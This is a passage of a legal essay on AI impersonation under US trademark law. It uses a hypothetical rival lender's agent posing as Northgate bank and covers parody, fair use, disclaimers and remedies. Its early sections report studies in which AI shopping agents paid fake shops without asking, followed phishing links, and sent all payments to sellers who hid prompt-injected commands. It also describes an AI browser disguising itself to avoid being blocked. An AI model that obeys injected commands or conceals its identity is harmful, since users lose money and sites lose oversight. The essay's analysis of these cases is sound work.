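The security firm Netcraft, in *Large Language Models Are Falling for Phishing Scams* (2025), asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models for the login pages of 50 brands, using the kind of wording a customer who had lost a bookmark might use. The answers led to 97 domains, of which 64 belonged to the right company. Another 28 were unregistered, parked or inactive, so a fraudster might have been able to buy some of them and put up a fake login page. The remaining five belonged to unrelated businesses. About a third of the domains were wrong, although nobody had tried to trick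 the models. Netcraft also found that the AI search engine Perplexity once gave an imitation as its first result when asked for the login page of the bank Wells Fargo.

Another security firm, Guardio, tested an agent that could act on what it found. For *Scamlexity* (2025), its researchers built a fake Walmart shop and told the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser to buy an Apple Watch there. In some attempts the assistant stopped or left the user to finish the checkout. In others it put the watch in the basket, filled in the user's saved address and card details, and paid without asking. Guardio did not give a failure rate.

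Guardio's second test is closer to the Northgate example. The researchers sent an email that claimed to be from Wells Fargo but came from an address at an unrelated email service and linked to a real phishing page. Comet opened the link and invited the user to enter her login details. She had not seen the sender's address or chosen to follow the link, so she had lost the two best chances to notice the fraud. Her own assistant had also made the page seem legitimate by taking her there.

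Microsoft's researchers studied false credentials in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal and colleagues, 2025). They set up a simulated market in which AI agents bought meals and services from other agents acting for businesses. Some sellers invented distinctions, such as a mention in the Michelin Guide. Others hid commands in their messages, a technique known as prompt injection. The results depended heavily on the model:

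| Customer's model | Response to false credentials | Response to hidden commands |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Largely unaffected | Vulnerable to the strongest commands |
| GPT-4o | Largely unaffected | All payments went to the dishonest seller |
| GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b | Paid dishonest sellers more | All payments went to the dishonest seller |

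The results in the last column are dramatic but have little to do with trademarks. A hidden command to send money makes no claim about who the seller is, so it is closer to hacking than to mislabeling. The false credentials are better evidence, because a restaurant that invents a Michelin listing is claiming another company's approval, which section 43(a) expressly covers. Two of the five models spent more because of such claims.

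Developers have since replaced all these models, and current ones may have much lower rates. But the 2026 test of shopping advice that Landymore reported still found leading chatbots sending people to sites that impersonated real retailers. Software can be wrong about who is behind a product, and how often depends on the model and the trick.

This affects how confusion can be proved. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, whereas a misleading package fools only some shoppers because shoppers differ. A rival that finds a sentence that deceives a popular assistant may fool most of its users one day and almost none the next, if the developer issues an update. Northgate would need to test the version in use at the time, and test it many times, much as it would survey human customers, because results from an earlier or later version would prove very little.

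The court would also have to decide how careful an agent should be. Software can look up a bank's registered web address in a moment, which a person can't easily do while talking on the phone. If most assistants make that check, a crude fake that fools only one product that doesn't is weak evidence against the impostor and fairly good evidence against the product's developer. De Amstalden and Schafer's remark that the second audience is made up of developers makes most sense here, because developers can build the check into an agent.

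### Systems that get their own names wrong

A customer's agent could also ask the other system who made it, but this was unreliable with the models of a few years ago. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) studied 27 language models by reading their documentation, asking questions such as "Who are you?", and comparing their outputs. Seven of the 27 misstated their identity.

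The researchers also collected examples from users. When one user asked Google's chatbot Bard in Chinese whether the Chinese company Baidu had developed it, Bard said yes and then denied that Google had. It gave the same answers when the user switched to English. The researchers concluded that the false names were hallucinations rather than evidence that one company had copied another's model, because the models' outputs differed clearly from those of the models they claimed to be. They attributed the errors to poor fine-tuning, a later stage of training in which a developer can teach a model what it is. In December 2024, users noticed that V3, a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, often identified itself as ChatGPT.

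These figures are historical and are weak evidence of how often current models get their names wrong. But they show that a system can give a false identity without anyone intending to deceive, since Google had no reason to want Bard to advertise Baidu. They also show why repeated questioning is a poor check, since Bard's later answers merely agreed with its first. An agent checking whether it has reached Northgate should rely on something the other system can't simply assert, such as the address the agent is connected to or a digital certificate that the bank controls.

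### When the customer's agent is fooled

Suppose a customer tells her agent to ask Northgate for its rate on a $10,000 loan, and to accept if the rate is below 8 per cent. The agent reaches the rival's system, which identifies itself as Northgate's assistant. The agent gives it her account number in the second message and receives a quote of 7.5 per cent in the third.

If the agent then reports that Northgate is offering 7.5 per cent and she tells it to go ahead, the law needs no adjustment, because she believes that the bank is lending her the money. The program passed the lie on to her, as a husband who took the call might have done. Bird & Bird's approach handles this case well.

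Now suppose the agent accepts without asking. Bird & Bird suggest that in such cases a person may be confused only on delivery, but the confusion seems to begin earlier. The customer asked for a Northgate loan, and when the contract is made she assumes that she is getting one. The rival's first letter is likely to correct that mistake. The rival could object that its greeting didn't cause her belief, which she already held when she gave the instruction. But the greeting made that belief false, because without it her agent would presumably have kept looking for the bank.

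Northgate might argue more directly that the AI agent's mistake is legally the customer's. Agency law treats knowledge in a similar way. What an employee learns at work generally counts as known to the employer, so a company can't claim ignorance of a warning by keeping it from its directors. But the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the standard summary of the American rules, treats a computer program as an instrumentality of the person using it, not as a legal agent.

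In practice, that may help Northgate more than the agency rule would. If a carpenter cuts a shelf too short because his tape measure is faulty, the mistake is his, even though the tape measure has no beliefs. Courts already treat what software does as the act of the business using it. Pane describes a 2022 Austrian case in which Google's system automatically put a competitor's mark into a company's advertisement. The Supreme Court held the company liable even though it had not asked for those words. Treating a program's error as its user's error would go only slightly further.

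American contract law also attributes the program's actions to its user. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two electronic agents can make a contract even if no person reviews the terms. The customer may therefore owe money to a lender she has never heard of, unless she can undo the contract because of the fraud.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the best-known ruling on a mistake between programs, Singapore's highest court looked instead at the programmer's state of mind. Trading software had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market price after a fault on an exchange, and the court had to decide whether anyone had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake. Its approach made sense for software that always gives the same output for the same input, and the court confined its reasoning to such programs. It would be odd to ask what the developer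 of a general-purpose assistant believed about Northgate, a bank the developer may never have thought about. It makes more sense to ask what the customer believed, since the customer named the bank.

### The fifth message, when no person reads it

The argument from agency law could also hurt Northgate. In the original example, the rival's system discloses its real owner in the fifth message. Suppose the customer's agent gives more weight to the low rate than to the lender's name, and accepts without telling her about the change. If the agent's knowledge counts as hers, she knew who the lender was. The rival could then argue that nobody was confused at the point of sale, although she would have sworn that she was borrowing from Northgate. The disclosure would excuse the four earlier messages even though no human had read any of the exchange.

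A court can avoid this by remembering that the purpose of imputation is to decide who bears the consequences of a warning. The confusion test concerns what customers probably believe, and a legal rule that treats a customer as knowing something doesn't make her believe it. The judge should therefore ask whether agents like the customer's normally pass such a disclosure on. If they do, the fifth message corrects the mistake about as well as it would on the phone, but if they usually drop the disclosure, the message corrects nothing. A lender that deals with many such agents is in a good position to find out which they do.

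The case is harder when the instruction names no brand. Suppose the customer asks for "the cheapest loan from a lender you trust". Her agent, which deals only with banks on a list of established ones, accepts the rival's claim to be Northgate and takes out the loan. She has no belief about Northgate, so if only the human buyer's confusion counts, nobody was confused about the source of the loan. Yet the bank's name got the rival past the agent's check, much as a borrowed name got an oil trader to take a call from Pegasus.

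Bird & Bird mention the view that only people who don't care about brands will leave them out of their instructions. That is plausible for their example, a standing order for the cheapest washing powder, but less so for a loan. The customer cares who the lender is, but she has left the agent to judge whom to trust, and the agent used Northgate's reputation to decide. This is the case where a repaired version of Pane's amendment would achieve something that existing law probably can't.

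### Agents that hide from websites

The identity of the customer's agent can also be in doubt. Amazon has been fighting Perplexity over this since 2025. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), when a user tells Comet's assistant to find a product on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's own browser communicates with Amazon.

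A browser normally sends websites a "user-agent string", a line of text that names the software. Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome, but Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. In a warning letter, Amazon accused Perplexity of "disguising Comet as a Google Chrome browser", as Payments Dive reported. Amazon then sued in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity had deliberately configured the software "to not identify" the agent's activities, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025).

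Amazon's claims on appeal rested on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute, not on trademark law. A trial judge granted a preliminary injunction in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit overturned it on 4 August. The federal statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges held that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. They reasoned that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", a passage quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could criminalise people who merely used an AI browser.

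On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's next attempt to keep Perplexity out, so the August ruling stands (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then changed its approach, filing an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse and accuses Perplexity of misleading a court*, 2026). Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, partly because, it says, Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing.

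The August opinion fits the idea that a fooled program is a fooled customer's instrument, but it doesn't establish it. The judges said they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and left tort claims open. Even so, Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) suggests that the ruling may give AI developers some protection. Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, points out that if the user is the one who enters the site, Amazon may be able to sue its own customers. The court expressly left Amazon free to regulate them through its terms of service.

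Trademark law would probably not have served Amazon better. If Comet borrowed a name, it was Google's, so a claim under section 32 would belong to Google. Amazon's servers were also letting in a visitor, not choosing a product. Finally, a user-agent string is a poor sign of who made a browser. By an old convention, nearly every browser's string begins with "Mozilla", and Perplexity built Comet on the same open-source code that underlies Chrome.

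Amazon's real objection is that Comet didn't identify itself as an AI agent. Trademark law forbids people to pass themselves off as somebody else, but it has never required shoppers to identify themselves. There may be good reasons for a shopper's agent not to identify itself, since a seller that recognises it can refuse to deal with it. De Amstalden and Schafer give the example of BargainFinder, a 1995 price comparison program that failed commercially because many online sellers blocked it.

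### A bill against concealed bots

Representatives Laurel Lee, Valerie Foushee and Gus Bilirakis introduced the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act on 23 July 2026 to require the announcement. Two months later it was still in a House committee (Brown 2026, *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping*). Its main supporters are publishers, because AI companies' crawlers copy their articles, but the bill's definition of a bot expressly includes AI agents.

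A "stealth bot" is one that visits a website without first disclosing its identity and purpose, for instance because its user-agent string is inaccurate. The bill contains two bans:

- Nobody may send a stealth bot to a site in a way that is reasonably likely to "damage, impair, or burden" the site's technical or commercial operation.
- Nobody may intentionally disguise a bot as a human user in connection with a generative AI model or service. This ban doesn't depend on any likely harm to the site.

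The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the bans (Ripon Advance, *Lee’s bipartisan bill would create transparency standards to help thwart stealth bots*, 2026). The penalty could reach $53,000 per violation (Stan, *300 publishers take their fight against AI stealth bots to Congress*, 2026).

An assistant that browses as Comet did could well qualify as a stealth bot. Whether the first ban applied would depend on what counts as a burden on a site's commercial operation. Amazon complains that shopping agents bypass the personalised recommendations on its pages, and would surely call that a burden. A customer might answer that she has a right to ignore them.

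Critics say the bill would hurt people who need to stay anonymous. *Breaking the Open Web Won't Stop the Bad Bots* (Bailey and Vartanian, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that used automated collection to analyse more than 31,000 financial disclosures by government officials. *The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Doesn't Target Bad Bots* (Daly and Noble, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, makes a similar objection. Brown adds that a study of whether a company charges different people different prices may fail if every request identifies the researcher.

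A rule modelled on trademark confusion would avoid most of this. It would not apply to the journalist's unnamed program, which uses nobody else's identity, but it would apply to a crawler that claimed to be Google's to get past a publisher's defences. It would also apply to the rival lender, which the bill would probably miss. The bill defines a bot as software that "retrieves, scans, indexes, scrapes, or otherwise accesses" a website or other online source, whereas the rival's support agent waits for customers to contact it. In a conversation between the two programs, the bill would more naturally apply to the customer's agent, which might have to identify itself to an impostor.

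## Parody, fair reference and disclaimers

A comedian who clones the voice of Northgate's chief executive for a sketch wants the audience to recognise the man and know he isn't really speaking. A newspaper that reports on the bank has to print its name. Both use the bank's identity without permission, and either may confuse some people. If any likely confusion were enough for liability, trademark owners could suppress much ordinary speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. Courts have therefore limited the confusion test for artistic works, jokes and plain references.

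### A film about two other dancers

Federico Fellini's film *Ginger and Fred* (1986) follows two fictional Italian cabaret dancers who once made their living imitating Ginger Rogers and Fred Astaire. Rogers sued the producers and distributors under section 43(a), arguing that the title would make people think she had approved the film or that it was about her. She supported this with a survey and with evidence that the distributor's publicists, on first hearing the title, had started collecting old photographs of her and Astaire for the advertisements.

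She lost. The trial judge held that the Lanham Act did not apply to a relevant title of an artistic work. In *Rogers v. Grimaldi* (1989), which WIPO, the United Nations' intellectual property agency, reproduces, the Second Circuit thought this went too far, because someone who buys a book, like someone who buys a can of peas, has a right not to be misled about its source. But it also rejected Rogers's proposal that artists could use a celebrity's name only if they had no other way to say what the work was about. Under the court's own test, a title containing a celebrity's name normally violates the Act only in two situations:

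- The title has no artistic relevance to the work.
- The title has some relevance, but it explicitly misleads people about the work's source or content.

The most important word in the test is "explicitly." The court said that the title *Jane Fonda's Workout Book* explicitly indicates that Fonda was involved, and that the words "an authorized biography" explicitly indicate approval. The Act would apply if either statement were false. The song title "Bette Davis Eyes" makes no such claim, even if some listeners suppose that Davis agreed to it. Neither did Fellini's title, so the court ruled for the film even though it accepted that some people might be mistaken. A survey that would help a plaintiff under the ordinary factors may therefore be no help under *Rogers*.

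### The dog toy

Other courts later applied the test to the contents of artistic works as well as their titles, and the Ninth Circuit applied it to a dog toy. VIP Products sold a squeaky rubber version of a Jack Daniel's whiskey bottle under the name "Bad Spaniels". The toy replaced "Old No. 7 Brand" on the real label with "The Old No. 2 On Your Tennessee Carpet".

The Supreme Court reversed the Ninth Circuit in 2023. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion, reprinted in University of Iowa's *Jack Daniel's v. VIP Products*, held that *Rogers* does not apply when a defendant uses a mark to identify the source of its own goods. VIP had used "Bad Spaniels" this way. It said in its complaint that it owned the trademark, and the toy's cardboard tag showed the name opposite the logo for VIP's whole range. Kagan reasoned that most brand names express something, so if a humorous message were enough to trigger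 *Rogers*, few cases would reach the question of confusion.

She did not decide whether *Rogers* was right about films and songs. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for himself and two others, warned lower courts to handle *Rogers* with care because it isn't clear whether its test comes from the Constitution or only from a reading of the statute.

Parody still counts in the ordinary test, because people don't often think a company is making fun of itself. The case went back to the Arizona trial court, which had found confusion likely in 2018. Debevoise's *Key Trademark Developments in 2025* (2026) explains that in January 2025 the court looked at the same evidence, decided that the toy was a successful parody, and found that Jack Daniel's had not proved likely confusion. The court still prohibited the toy for tarnishment, a separate claim that protects famous marks from reputational harm whether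 or not anyone is confused.

That prohibition lasted until 4 August 2026, when the Ninth Circuit ordered judgment for VIP in *VIP Products v. Jack Daniel's Properties* (2026). Jack Daniel's had relied on an expert who argued from general research that people feel disgust when they connect food or drink with excrement. He had not studied the toy itself and had ignored that it was a joke. Tushnet (2026), in *not with a bang, but with a whimper of whipped dogs*, identifies another mistake as the key legal error. The trial court had treated all the marks on the bottle as famous, although the evidence showed fame only for the Jack Daniel's name and the bottle's overall look.

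The Ninth Circuit also repeated a definition under which a parody must convey two contradictory messages, that it is the original and that it is not. The sound of a good voice clone conveys only the first, so the second has to come from what the clone says or how its maker presents it.

### What remains of *Rogers*

Two weeks later a federal judge in California dismissed a case under *Rogers*. The surf company Lost had used the mark "Mayhem" since 1986. In 2025 Lady Gaga released an album called *Mayhem*, toured under that name and sold clothing with the word on it. Lost alleged that one design was nearly identical to its own. Loeb & Loeb's *Lost International, LLC v. Germanotta* (2026) explains that under the test the defendant must first show that the use is part of an expressive work, and the plaintiff must then show that the use is irrelevant to the work or explicitly misleading. Lost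 did not dispute relevance. It alleged that Gaga meant to mislead people, but it could not point to any statement connecting her clothes with the company.

The Fashion Law's *Lady Gaga Beats “Mayhem” Trademark Fight Against Surf Brand* (2026) stresses that the ruling covered T-shirts, which both sides sell, as well as the album. Including the shirts is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's decision, because "Mayhem" on a shirt arguably identifies it as merchandise from Gaga's tour, much as "Bad Spaniels" identified the source of the toy. A guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Resolving Conflicts Between Trademark and Free Speech Rights* (2023), credits the law professor Jake Linford with noticing that Kagan's examples of proper *Rogers* cases concern the titles and contents of artistic works, not T-shirts. JD Supra's *Why Lady Gaga Prevailed in the “Mayhem” Trademark Dispute* advises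 against reading the Gaga ruling broadly, because the Ninth Circuit has narrowed *Rogers* in other cases since 2023.

One of the recent Ninth Circuit cases resembles AI imitation more closely. The artist Ryder Ripps and a collaborator sold digital tokens linked to the same cartoon apes as a well-known collection, the Bored Ape Yacht Club, and used its marks. Ripps called this a satirical protest against imagery he considered racist. Debevoise reports that the court held in 2025 that *Rogers* could not protect the sellers, because they had used the marks as brands for their own tokens. But a defendant without that protection can still win, and the court overturned the ruling against the sellers because the evidence on confusion was too mixed to decide without a trial.

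### Naming a company in order to talk about it

Nominative fair use, which Cohere relied on, is simpler and matters more for most AI assistants. Arent Fox's *Name That Circuit Split* explains that the speaker has to use the mark to name its owner's goods or services, not the speaker's own. *Is This Going to Be on the Test* notes that journalists depend on the doctrine to name sports teams and bands, and shoppers depend on it for reviews that compare products by name.

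The Ninth Circuit first set out the doctrine in *New Kids on the Block v. News America Publishing* (1992), after newspapers had invited readers to vote by telephone for their favourite member of the band. The newspapers could not run such a poll without naming the New Kids. The court allowed such references on three conditions: the product is hard to identify without the mark, the speaker uses no more of the mark than necessary, and the speaker does nothing to suggest that the owner sponsors or endorses the reference.

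Courts disagree about what happens when a speaker meets these conditions but people are confused anyway. In the Ninth Circuit, the three conditions replace the usual factors. In the Third Circuit, nominative fair use is a defence that can succeed even if confusion is likely. Morgan Lewis' *Second Circuit Highlights Splits on Nominative Trademark Fair Use* explains that the Second Circuit rejected both approaches in 2016, in a dispute between the owner of a computer security certification and a school that taught exam preparation. Courts in that circuit now consider the three conditions together with the *Polaroid* factors. The Supreme Court declined to settle the disagreement, according to JD Supra's *Circuit Split Remains*.

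Suppose an AI assistant correctly tells a user that The Guardian has reported a rise in Northgate's loan rates, and gives a link. It could hardly credit the newspaper without naming it. If it doesn't display the newspaper's masthead or call itself a partner, it meets all three conditions. (An assistant that attributes an invented article to The Guardian does not, as the publishers suing Cohere argue.)

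Some readers will still assume that The Guardian has licensed its articles to the assistant's developer, because other publishers have announced such deals. In the Third Circuit, that assumption should not matter if the assistant meets the conditions, but a judge in New York could count it as evidence of confusion.

In the Jack Daniel's dog toy case, some respondents to the company's survey said that the toy's maker must have needed permission. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in a separate opinion that such answers may reflect only a mistaken belief about the law, and that companies able to pay for surveys could use them to block parodies. Her warning applies even more strongly to accurate citations. If a belief that somebody must have bought a licence were enough to show confusion, each new licensing deal would make it riskier to cite a newspaper without a licence, even though the citations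 had not changed.

The English judge in the Getty case counted users' belief in a licence from Getty as confusion. That was reasonable for watermarks, because Stable Diffusion had put Getty's mark on its own pictures and had no need to mention Getty. The assistant, however, needs to use The Guardian's name because it is talking about the newspaper.

### Satire and role play

A satirical video of Northgate's chief executive is easy to defend if the joke is obvious. The cloned executive might, for example, sing about overdraft fees while feeding customers' savings into a shredder. Even if he introduces himself as the head of Northgate, viewers will take that as a line in a sketch, not as a claim about who made the video.

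In a second version, the same clone sits at a desk and calmly announces that the bank will freeze withdrawals on Friday. Kagan's opinion requires a parody to contain contrasts that make the ridicule clear to the audience, and this video has none, even if its maker finds it funny. A court could also find the clone's announcement explicitly misleading, since nothing in the video suggests that anyone other than the executive is speaking. Northgate would still have to show that the maker used its name in trade.

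The bank could not easily rely on tarnishment in either case. The federal claim protects only marks that the general American public recognises, a standard the Ninth Circuit described as being a "household name". A bank well known to its customers but not nationally would probably fail. The statute also exempts parody and criticism of a famous company, provided the speaker isn't using the mark as a brand.

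A role-play chatbot of a living celebrity is harder to classify, and much depends on what the company is selling. Suppose a games studio writes an interactive comedy in which a caricature of a film star runs for mayor. The star's name identifies a character, as it did in Fellini's film, and the studio has a good argument under *Rogers*. Now suppose another company sells subscriptions to a bot with the star's name, face and voice, and advertises it as a chance to talk to her. That company is using her name to sell its own service, so a judge would probably apply the ordinary confusion test.

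The company could reply that Jane Fonda's name only describes what the bot does, as Babe Ruth's photographs described what was in the calendar. By analogy with the Second Circuit's examples of titles, "Jane Fonda's Fitness Coach" would indicate that Fonda had taken part, while "Fitness Chat in the Style of Jane Fonda" would not, though some customers might still guess that she had agreed. A judge would also have to decide whether a conversation that software improvises is an artistic work. If the bot tells a user that it is Fonda, the claim is clearly explicit, but the company might say that the user had asked the bot to stay in character.

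### Disney and Character.AI

The best-known dispute over character bots ended before any court considered these arguments. Character.AI lets people create AI characters and talk to them, and some of the bots reportedly played figures from Star Wars, Marvel and Pixar films. In September 2025 the Walt Disney Company, which owns all three franchises, sent Character.AI a cease-and-desist letter. Disney said in a statement, quoted in MLex's *Disney sends cease and desist letter to Character.AI* (2025), that the bots led people "to falsely believe that Disney has licensed these characters". TheWrap's *Disney Hits Character.AI With Cease-and-Desist Over Unauthorized Character Use* reports that Character.AI removed the Disney characters after receiving the letter.

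Disney had a plausible confusion claim. It licenses its characters widely, so users had good reason to think it had licensed these. Nominative fair use would not have helped much, because a bot that plays Darth Vader offers users its own Vader rather than referring to Disney's. *Rogers* might have protected a user's story with Vader in it, but it is a weaker defence for a platform that attracts customers with a list of famous names.

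But Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that Disney's main concern was long-term damage to its brand, rather than confusion. The letter cited research by two advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, which had found bots on the platform engaging in "grooming and sexual exploitation". A parent who discovers such a conversation may be appalled whether or not she thinks Disney approved the bot.

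Tarnishment fits that complaint better. The Ninth Circuit accepted in 2026 that using a famous mark on a pornographic or illegal product may tarnish it, and Disney's marks are famous. Disney would still have needed evidence about these bots, not just general research on how people react to unpleasant associations. A copyright claim would have been simpler because it does not depend on what users believe or on harm to a brand's reputation. The letter relied on copyright as well as trademarks, so the removal shows that the threat worked but not which claim Character.AI was worried about.

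### Which mistake a notice corrects

Courts treat a disclaimer on an imitation as evidence of what people believe, not as a defence in itself, and it may do little to decide a case. The back of the dog toy's tag said that the product was "not affiliated with Jack Daniel Distillery". The trial court found confusion likely in 2018 and not proved in 2025, although the disclaimer was the same. The result changed because the court gave more weight to the joke, which a shopper could see without turning over the tag.

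A notice may also correct one mistake and leave another. In 2024 San Francisco, which owns the mark "San Francisco International Airport", sued over Oakland's plan to call its airport "San Francisco Bay Oakland International Airport". According to Debevoise, the judge thought that clear labels on booking websites made travellers less likely to book the wrong airport, but still prohibited the name for the time being because it implied that the two airports were connected. For much the same reason, the judge in the Cameo case found OpenAI's logo on Sora videos insufficient.

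The notice "I am an AI" has this weakness in an extreme form. A caller learns from it that she is talking to an AI, but she also needs to know whom the AI represents. Real banks use AI assistants too, so she can hear the notice and still believe she has reached Northgate. It might even strengthen her belief if she is used to hearing the same words from her real bank. The fake Gemini bot that sold "Google Coin" truthfully called itself an AI assistant in its first sentence, and that statement was part of the fraud.

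The disclaimer "I am not connected with Northgate" directly addresses the bank's complaint, whether a person or a program says it. Its effect still depends on when people hear it, as the rival lender's fifth message showed, and on whether the system later contradicts it. A chatbot may display a notice at the top of the screen and then tell the user, forty messages later, that it does work for the bank. A parody also sends contradictory messages, but its audience can see how they fit together, while the chatbot's user has to decide which one to believe and will often choose the more recent and more specific one.

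Northgate's survey could measure the effect of each notice separately. In the earlier example, the net rate of confusion was 40 per cent, after subtracting the control group's 15 per cent. The expert could add three more groups, one hearing "I am an AI" at the start of the call, one hearing "I am not connected with Northgate", and one hearing both. If those groups' rates were 52, 22 and 20 per cent, the net rates would be 37, 7 and 5 per cent. On these invented figures, the AI notice would have removed almost none of the confusion, while the notice about affiliation would have reduced it to a level that usually helps the defendant. People's reasons for their answers would show how much of the remaining confusion was only the mistaken belief about permission that worried Sotomayor.

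The results might differ for the spokeswoman. The disclaimer "I am an AI" corrects the belief that she is speaking to the caller, but it does not tell callers whether she agreed to the use of her voice. Neither does a statement that the agent has no connection with the bank. Callers could reasonably think that she had recorded advertisements for Northgate and then sold her voice to a competitor. To correct that belief, the rival would have to announce that it had copied her voice without permission, and it would do better to use another voice than to make that announcement.

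## Who can sue, what they can win, and how other impersonation rules are built

The rival lender deceives Northgate's callers, but none of them can sue it under the Lanham Act. Section 32 gives the claim to the registrant. Section 43(a) is worded more broadly and lets anyone sue who believes he or she "is or is likely to be damaged", but the Supreme Court read those words narrowly in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014).

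Static Control sold chips that other companies used to refurbish Lexmark's toner cartridges, and it alleged that Lexmark had told those companies the chips were illegal. The Supreme Court let Static Control sue for false advertising. It held that a plaintiff must have suffered harm to a commercial interest in its reputation or sales, and that the defendant's false statement must have caused that harm fairly directly. Justice Antonin Scalia added that a consumer who is "hoodwinked" into buying a disappointing product may have a real injury but cannot sue under the Lanham Act.

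Courts have since applied this reasoning to false association. The Federal Circuit took a similar view of registrations in 2025, when a doll collector objected to a company's registering "Rapunzel" for dolls. Debevoise reports that the court ruled she could not bring the challenge because registering a generic name would harm only other businesses, though it left open the possibility that consumers could object on other grounds.

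The *Lexmark* conditions exclude some businesses too. The companies that wired money in the alleged $129 million fraud were its direct victims, but they lost cash rather than sales or reputation. The law firms whose attorneys the callers allegedly imitated would have a better Lanham Act claim.

When the user bears the loss, her protection therefore depends on what the target chooses to do. Northgate may prefer not to publicise the fraud, or may settle by selling the rival a licence to its name. Even a victory may not help her. If Google sued the sellers of Google Coin and won their profits, it would receive money taken from the deceived buyers, and the Act would not require Google to pass it on.

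Deceived users have to sue under a different law. New York's General Business Law lets anyone injured by a deceptive business practice sue for actual losses or $50, whichever is greater. Lehrman and Sage, the voice actors who sued Lovo, kept a claim under this law even though the people misled were Lovo's customers. Lovo had promised subscribers full commercial rights in the cloned voices. Judge Oetken reasoned that subscribers who used the clones could themselves be liable to the actors, so they had bought something worth less than Lovo promised. The actors could sue over that deception because it had allegedly diverted their customers. Both the person deceived and the person copied can therefore sue under the statute, although the $50 minimum is too little to justify hiring a lawyer.

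### Stopping the impostor

An injunction is often what a trademark owner wants most. Since 2020, the Lanham Act has required courts to presume that infringement causes harm that money cannot repair, unless the defendant shows otherwise. An owner can also get a temporary order long before trial. Cameo got its first order against OpenAI 24 days after suing.

Northgate could easily serve such an order on the rival lender. If Northgate didn't know who ran the agent, it would have to sue a "John Doe" and ask the judge for permission to demand records from the phone company, the web host or the AI developer. The records might lead to a false name or a foreign address. An injunction also binds people who know about it and actively help the defendant, so a developer that kept the agent running after receiving the order would risk violating it.

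Congress dealt with anonymous impostors in the domain name provision, section 43(d). A trademark owner who cannot find the person who registered an infringing domain name can sue the domain name itself. The court can transfer the name to the owner but cannot award damages. An amendment could allow the same kind of suit against an AI agent's telephone number or its account with a developer, since these exist even when the operator is hidden. Such a suit would not help against a fraudster who runs the model on his own computer.

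A published model is harder still, because a court can order the developer to take down its copy, but other people will have downloaded the model and may never hear of the order. Section 36 of the Act also lets a court order infringing labels in the defendant's possession destroyed, along with the "plates, molds, matrices, and other means of making the same". A model trained specifically to pose as Northgate looks rather like a mould, but a general-purpose model is more like a printing press, and destroying a press because one customer printed false labels on it would be disproportionate.

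It can also be hard to tell whether a defendant has obeyed a court order. Lovo told the two actors that it had removed their clones from its service, but they alleged that the voices were still available. An AI agent may behave well in one conversation and badly in the next, so Northgate should ask for the right to test the agent repeatedly and inspect its instructions.

### The defendant's profits

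Under section 35, a successful plaintiff can ask for the defendant's profits. The plaintiff has to prove only the defendant's sales, and the defendant must then prove its costs and show which sales did not result from its use of the mark.

Suppose the rival lender's agent took 50,000 calls, 10 of every 100 callers borrowed, and the lender made $400 on each loan. Its profit would be $2 million. In the test described earlier, 6 of every 100 callers still borrowed when the agent named the lender in its first message. The lender could argue that the false identity won only 4 loans per 100 callers, which would cut the award to $800,000. But the same test would show that the lender knew how many extra loans it gained by delaying the disclosure.

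Until 2020 several appeals courts awarded profits only against wilful infringers. The Supreme Court rejected that rule in *Romag Fasteners v. Fossil*. Romag made magnetic snaps for handbags, and factories in China had put counterfeit Romag snaps on Fossil's bags. The jury found that Fossil had acted in "callous disregard" of Romag's rights, but not wilfully. The Court held that this finding did not rule out an award of profits, although the defendant's state of mind remains very important.

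The ruling matters most for developers, because a developer that ignores reports of its assistant claiming to be Northgate may be callous without wanting to deceive anyone. But there may be little profit to recover, because someone who pays $20 a month for a general assistant isn't paying for its occasional claim to be a bank.

*Dewberry Group v. Dewberry Engineers* (2025) limits whose profits a court can award. Dewberry Group, a property company, reported losses while affiliates with the same owner earned tens of millions of dollars. A trial judge counted the affiliates' profits and awarded Dewberry Engineers almost $43 million. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award because the Act refers to the "defendant's profits" and Dewberry Engineers had not sued the affiliates. If the rival lender ran its agent through one company and booked the loans through another, Northgate would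 need to sue both. The Court did not decide whether a judge may look beyond a defendant's accounts when they understate its real gains.

### Damages and counterfeits

Northgate could also claim its own losses, such as profits on loans it would otherwise have made and the cost of warning customers. A court may award up to three times the proven loss, but only to compensate the plaintiff, not to punish the defendant. State law can allow punitive damages as well. In *Waits v. Frito-Lay*, the singer kept $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages under California law.

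Losses are hard to prove when the conversations are private, so statutory damages can be attractive. A plaintiff can choose them only if the defendant used a counterfeit, meaning a fake that is identical or nearly identical to a registered mark, for goods or services the registration covers. For each mark and each type of goods or services, the award is $1,000 to $200,000, or up to $2 million if the counterfeiting was wilful. The rival's use of "Northgate" for loans could well qualify, but imitating the spokeswoman's voice could not, because her voice is not a registered mark.

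These limits do not rise with the number of victims. Fifty thousand calls about loans involve one mark and one type of service, so the maximum is still $2 million.

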